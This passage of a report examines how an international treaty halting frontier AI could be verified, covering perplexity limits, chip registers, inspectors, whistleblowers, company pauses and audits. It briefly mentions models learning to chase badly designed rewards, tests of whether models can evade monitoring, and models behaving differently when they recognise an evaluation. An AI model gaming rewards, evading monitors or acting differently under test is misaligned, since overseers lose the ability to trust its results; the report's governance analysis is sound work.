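| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also warned that developers could easily game the measure and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Developers normally compete to lower loss, but a limit would give them a reason to keep it high. A company might leave some material out of the first stage and teach it in the second.

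Pachocki conceded that perplexity misses advances outside the first stage of training and is hard to compare between companies because they use different test texts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the companies' scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. An international body could test every model on one secret text, but it would need access to the raw models, which the leading companies guard closely.

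Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside the companies. These would probably be more informative than loss, but harder to write into a treaty as a single limit. Perplexity may still be a better measure than the number of operations. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers it to computation alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient training.

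### The costs of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues list the main costs themselves. The treaty would:

- give up useful AI that developers would otherwise have built
- create some openings for authoritarian government, since officials would track chips and researchers
- surrender the American lead in AI
- risk leaking secrets to foreign inspectors
- impose losses on industry and financial markets

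Scher and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence would be worse in several of these respects. If a private company succeeded, for example, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also recommend narrow powers and safeguards against misuse, but the halt might last decades, which is a long time to rely on safeguards. Whether a halt is worth its drawbacks depends heavily on the risk. They treat even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, but a reader who puts the chance at one in a million would reasonably reject the halt.

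The draft also assumes that the United States can't usefully stop alone, because Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this, estimating that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the United States might be able to regulate its own companies without a treaty. That argument works for a modest slowdown, but it doesn't help much with a halt of ten or twenty years, which would give any follower time to take the lead.

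Some people worry that the draft is too weak because it lets countries keep their chips, so a government that openly broke the treaty might build superintelligence before others could react. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think good monitoring and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

### Chip records, inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Two studies examine ways to check compliance with such a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates how soon each method could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that one layer might catch a violation that another missed. The table combines their findings with those of Scher and colleagues, who cover the chips in most detail.

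| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and registering chips | Days or weeks for the largest data centres | Uncertain at about 1,000 chips, and quite difficult below 100 |
| Inspectors in data centres | Possible with current technology | Needs constant access to sensitive sites |
| Monitoring built into chips | Two to five years for a robust version | Owners could probably bypass today's versions |
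| Interviews with AI researchers | Under a year | Researchers may fear their own government |
| Whistleblower programmes | Under a year | Somebody has to know and be willing to talk |
| National intelligence | In use already | Only some countries are good at it |

The methods that rely on people are ready soonest. They can also help establish whether a developer acted on a bad test result, which can't be determined from a chip register. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests interviewing researchers in neutral places with guarantees of safety, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that employees could confidentially see some of what their employer has told inspectors. Otherwise, an engineer who knows about a secret training run can't tell whether the company lied about it.

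Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work, and countries with weak intelligence services could rely on those of stronger countries for AI. But some of the strongest services belong to the United States and China. Kenya, for example, would probably hear about a Chinese violation from the United States and an American one from China, and might be unable to check either claim.

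### Has a company really paused?

OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objected that no outsider had seen Anthropic's original date or would see the training begin. The blogger still believed that Anthropic had delayed something, because it had disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

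Inspectors with access to chip records could determine whether a training run had started. A partial pause is harder to check. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but research on safety and security may continue. Anthropic decides which category the research belongs to, and a team that teaches a model to find flaws in its own code could plausibly describe the work as capabilities research or as safety and security research.

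Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define the term so that companies can't avoid a limit by relabelling their work. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities research, because wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than failing to restrict work that speeds AI up. They point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but a limit would then also restrict its safety research.

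### Registration, tripwires and audits

Chinese and Western scientists who meet as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have proposed measures less drastic than a ban. IDAIS (2023) called for governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, including copies and modified versions of open models. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for *tripwires* (signs of danger that set off a response agreed in advance) and contingency plans for when one is crossed.

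Under the 2024 proposal, developers would do only limited testing on models below an early-warning threshold. Above it, a developer would have to give its home government a *safety case*, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

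An international body would bring the national authorities together and set minimum standards. In time it could check whether each country applied them, much as aviation auditors check national regulators. Countries could also bar companies that didn't comply from their markets. This proposal is more specific than the call by Norway, Finland and others for an institution in September 2026. But IDAIS didn't set the thresholds, and the scientists acknowledged that methods for checking other states' claims still needed research.

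*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which a compute threshold triggers audits, with a network of national AI safety institutes in charge. Inspectors could tell when an audit was due just by counting operations, but they would still have to judge whether the model was safe, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone can do for the most dangerous systems.

### Secrets and faulty tests

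Two honest verifiers could disagree over the same results if an agreement used wording as vague as the Seoul ministers' "meaningfully assist", and they couldn't compare thresholds if one were secret, like the American threshold for hacking. Companies also withhold information. In November 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and the company removed a good deal from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish, who accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check but feared that full disclosure would show competitors how to go faster. Both points are reasonable, and a foreign inspector would probably get the same response. An AI system could one day examine the secret data and report only a conclusion, but *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that this is one to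 four years away, and both governments would have to trust the system.

Test results can mislead even when nobody withholds anything. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find how to bring it out. Models that recognise a test don't always behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models inclined to reason about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A verifier should therefore treat a score just under a threshold as uncertain.

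### Models that inspectors can't see or recall

Anthropic's figures of December 2026 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public model. An inspector who tested only public models would have missed all three. The draft treaty avoids this problem for new models because its checks begin before training.

Existing models are harder for the draft treaty to control. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty can't recall these models, so it bans training them further with more than 10²³ operations. Sixteen unmonitored chips would perform that many operations in 73 days, so someone could secretly break this limit in a tenth of the time needed to break the main one.

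The draft also lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this fairly safe in August 2025 because models at the time didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November 2026, METR had found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before and had attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Inspectors would now also have to find out what models are working on, which Scher and colleagues had warned would be harder to monitor than training and might become impossible to monitor.

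### When a government certifies its own companies

IDAIS would have developers make their case to their own national authorities, which may want them to succeed. The international body would therefore need a way to detect a national authority that approved everything.

The draft treaty requires two inspectors, one from the United States and one from China, to approve every monitored training run. China's inspector has no reason to favour an American company, although either inspector might refuse a harmless run to hold back a competitor.

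The protection is weaker outside declared facilities. A council consisting at first of the United States and China would have to approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. That concession may be necessary to get a military to agree, but a government could exploit it by moving its leading company's most secret work to a military site.

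Other countries could join the treaty, but they would have no vote unless they joined the council. The United States and China could agree to raise the training limit to 10²⁶ operations for everyone, and the other parties could not stop them.
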